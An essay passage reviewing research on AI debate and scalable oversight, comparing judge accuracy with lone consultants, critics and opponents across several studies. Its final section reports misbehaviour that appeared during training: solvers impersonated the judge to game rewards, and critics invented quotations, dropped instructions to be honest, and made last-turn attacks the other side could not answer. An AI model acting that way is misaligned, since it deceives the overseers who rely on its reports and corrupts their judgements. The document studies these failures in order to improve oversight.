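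Models do better with evidence they are shown. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, in three instalments. They compared each model's stated probability of guilt with an estimate from Bayes' rule. The large models' answers matched this estimate moderately well, and the small models' answers were more scattered. But the models eventually saw all the evidence, so they never had to account for anything the prosecution had left out.

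### Opponents who bring out hidden evidence

MixTalk does not include an opposing advisor. The evidence on adding one comes from debate experiments. In the early experiments, both debaters could see information that the judge could not.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei ran the first debate experiment in 2018, using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only a few pixels. The two debaters saw the whole image, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing pixels, which they could not fake. The judge identified 88.9% of the digits when the debaters chose six pixels, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 48.2%.

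The classifier had been trained on random pixels, so it treated the chosen pixels as if they were random, like the naive judge of the hand-picked test results. But in the digit game, the opponent could respond to a misleading pixel by revealing a more informative one. The published comparison is with random pixels, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding an opponent to a lone advisor.

Michael and colleagues made that comparison in 2023 with people as both debaters and judges, a set-up Julian Michael describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Only the debaters had read the story, which was 5,000 to 8,000 words long. Each question had two possible answers, and the debaters could support their side with quotations that the judge knew to be genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time with a debate and 74% of the time with a lone consultant who had an assigned answer. With GPT-4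 as the debater, debate had no clear advantage.

Khan and colleagues got better results from language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by selecting the most persuasive of several possible arguments at each turn. Quanta Magazine reports that model judges that had not read the story were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% without it. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without help. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges also became more accurate when the debaters had practised winning debates, but not when the models had practised persuading a judge without an opponent.

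Much of the improvement in these experiments comes from the opponent quoting evidence that the consultant left out. A consultant defending a false answer quotes the passages that seem to support it, and the judge can't look up the rest. The setup is close to the case in which Milgrom and Roberts expect opposition to help even a naive judge, since both sides can prove the same facts and want different verdicts. The improvement shrinks when the judge can also read the story.

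*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison in 2024 to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. In most of these tasks, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Debate still did better than assigned consultancy, but by a smaller margin, and it didn't consistently do better than having the judge answer without help.

### What a lone advisor should be compared with

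Assigned consultancy may be an unfairly weak baseline. If the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always agrees is right half the time, however much the consultant knows. Michael mentions an earlier model judge that believed the lone consultant in about 90% of cases. If that judge trusted true and false answers equally, it would be right 90% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 10% of the time otherwise, or 50% overall. Excessive trust doesn't seem to fully explain debate's advantage, because Michael found that the advantage remained with a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy.

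In open consultancy, as in ordinary use, the model chooses which answer to argue for. If it chooses the right answer 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it is also right 90% of the time. If a debate between two such models led the judge to the right answer 80% of the time, debate would look much better than assigned consultancy but worse than open consultancy.

Overall accuracy does not distinguish accepting a wrong answer from rejecting a right one, and that difference matters for safety. In this example, the judge in open consultancy accepts a wrong answer in 10% of cases. If the debate judge's errors are spread evenly, the debate judge accepts the model's wrong answer in only 2% of cases but rejects a right one in 18%. The 2024 experiments found a similar pattern. When the models could choose their side, judges were somewhat less accurate with debate than with a lone consultant,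 but less likely to accept a wrong answer that the model had chosen.

Researchers disagree about whether open consultancy could also work with an AI inclined to mislead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* credits the protocol partly to Fabien Roger. He argued that it could work with such an AI if developers train the AI to choose the answers and justifications that judges find most convincing. This relies on the truth usually being easier to argue for. Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, replied that non-expert judges would struggle to tell truth from lies if they heard only one side. For example, he said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw either one alone might accept it. In a debate, the judge sees both arguments and can compare them.

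The open consultancy baseline measures how much an opponent adds when the advisor usually tries to be right. The assigned consultancy baseline measures what happens when the advisor pushes for a particular verdict whether or not it is true, as the AI in the software audit does. A developer who doesn't know which kind of advisor they have would want both figures.

### Second opinions on visible work

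In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used open consultancy as the baseline and let the judge see everything. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, decided whether it agreed with the solution and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was the same but had no critic.

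They scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge that accepts every solution. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. For correct solutions, precision is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. For example, 60.8% of Claude Opus 4.6's puzzle solutions were correct. A judge that accepted all of them would have an accuracy of 60.8%, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.378, the average of 0.756 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones.

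In three of the original five model pairings, the critic raised macro-F1 by 0.07 to 0.16, and in the other two it made no significant difference. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal then added three pairings on mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* The table gives macro-F1 when the judge saw only the solution, when the solver also defended it, and when there was a critic. The last column compares the judge's plain accuracy when there was a critic with its plain accuracy when there was a lone consultant.

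| Task | Solver / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 |
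| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 |

The accuracy gains of 1.5 points or less are not statistically significant. In mathematics, judges in all three pairings did worse after reading the solver's defence than after seeing the solution alone, so the critic's measured benefit depends on which of these is the baseline. For gpt-oss, adding the critic only returned the judge's accuracy to its level with no advocacy.

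One reader objected that macro-F1 can favour debate even if the judges learn nothing. If half of all solutions are correct, a judge who guesses at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50 when it accepts half of them but only about 0.40 when it accepts 90%. Judges do tend to agree more with lone consultants. Elasky and colleagues checked this for the stronger Qwen pairing on code. Random guessing at the judges' actual acceptance rates would have favoured debate by about one point, compared with the 14 points they observed. The gains in plain accuracy also suggest the improvement is real.

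Because the judge already had the problem and the full solution, these gains came more from better checking than from the critic supplying missing evidence. In the original experiments, the critic helped only when it was better than a judge without a critic at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the three pairings that improved, judges ran their own checks in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. In the other two, judges checked less once a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31%, because it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

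Even the better judges may have relied heavily on the critic. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judge's improvement came from accepting a better-informed critic's conclusions without scrutiny. The gap in recall somewhat overstates this reliance, because a critic is wrong more often on hard problems, which the judge would also find hard.

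One critique produced nearly all of the benefit. Adding rebuttals from both sides changed few verdicts in the pairings that improved. On the coding problems, a second consultant with its own solution and defence helped less than the critic. The critic helped mainly by reducing the share of incorrect solutions that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

The critic in these experiments was asked for a second opinion and was free to agree, so it was not an opponent in the sense used here. The same reader complained that this makes the protocol an elaborate grading tool and does not test adversarial debate. A critic with no stake in the verdict may well be more useful than an opponent, but a developer would first have to know that the critic has no stake.

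### People and models as judges of the same debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes experiments with 507 people and several model judges. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of a claim about science or technology, for example that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. Each debater made three statements of at most 100 words. About half of the human judges started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

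People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. With a lone consultant, whom the experimenters assigned to either side, it did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Part of the gain from debate may be an artefact of the low starting point, because accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if every judge had ignored the debate and answered at random. Another group started at 52.0%, read a debate before a group discussion, and reached 63.0%. That rise supports the main result, although it was not significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

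The discussion itself added nothing. Voting after the debate worked better, with groups choosing correctly 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted more. Individual judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. Among those who had read a debate on the claim, about 61% of all answers were correct, compared with 75% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of answers were that confident.

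The results for model judges varied.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. A lone consultant reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%, about as much as debate did.

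The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate that gave equal time to a false claim could do more harm than good. To create more room for improvement, Carro and colleagues told models to start from a true general belief in half the cases and a false one in the rest. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4's. A model told to hold a false belief may keep defending it because it was told to, so it is only a rough stand-in for a person who is honestly mistaken.

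The debaters had no document that the judges couldn't see. But the human judges were not experts and knew much less about the topics than the debaters, so the debates gave them missing knowledge that they could not verify. For most of the larger models, missing knowledge was a smaller problem, and the result depended more on whether they could resist a persuasive false argument.

### Training against an opponent

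The experiments so far mostly measure how well a judge does with a given advisor. Developers also use judges' verdicts as rewards in training, and the advisor then learns whatever wins the judge's approval. This can include exploiting the judge's errors, which is called reward hacking, so a judge who is accurate at first may become less accurate as training continues.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent can prevent this. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read the solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same Gemini model also learned to play a critic, which received more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the right answers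 but used them only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to write remarks impersonating the judge or the critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. That compares with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues used the true answers as the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two figures. The two-point gain from adding a critic is less certain than the statistics suggest, because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent. The more useful result is that accuracy lasted, since a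 developer who lacks the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The judge could see the whole solution, so this is again mainly a case of better checking. Still, one of the critic's most effective moves was to point out steps the solver had skipped or claims it had not justified, which the judge often needed help to notice.

When the judge compared two of the model's solutions and rewarded the better one, without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the baseline. Both solutions could use the same tricks, and there was no critic to expose them. This resembles the case in which two sellers benefit from the same buyer's mistake.

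Critics can exploit the judge too, and Kenton and colleagues think critics will do so unless developers restrict them. In early trials with no length limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge was biased towards longer text. The researchers solved this with limits of 50 to 150 words, although a short limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

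The critic's incentives also overrode its instructions. One version of the prompt told it to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded. A critic that at first gives honest second opinions can become an opponent if its reward depends on rejection.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply greatly improved accuracy, bringing it close to that of the stronger judge with one critique. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but their critic wasn't learning to deceive, so there was less for a rebuttal to correct.

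Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who used smaller models and easier mathematics problems. There too, training with a critic and a weak judge made the solver more accurate than training without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected them. In some debates the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues note that the solver in that experiment could already do most of the problems before training. The published charts also come from only one run of each protocol.

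Both experiments used problems with a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder for a model judge to recognise on questions of judgement. Even in mathematics, the judge limited what a good critic could achieve. A critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.
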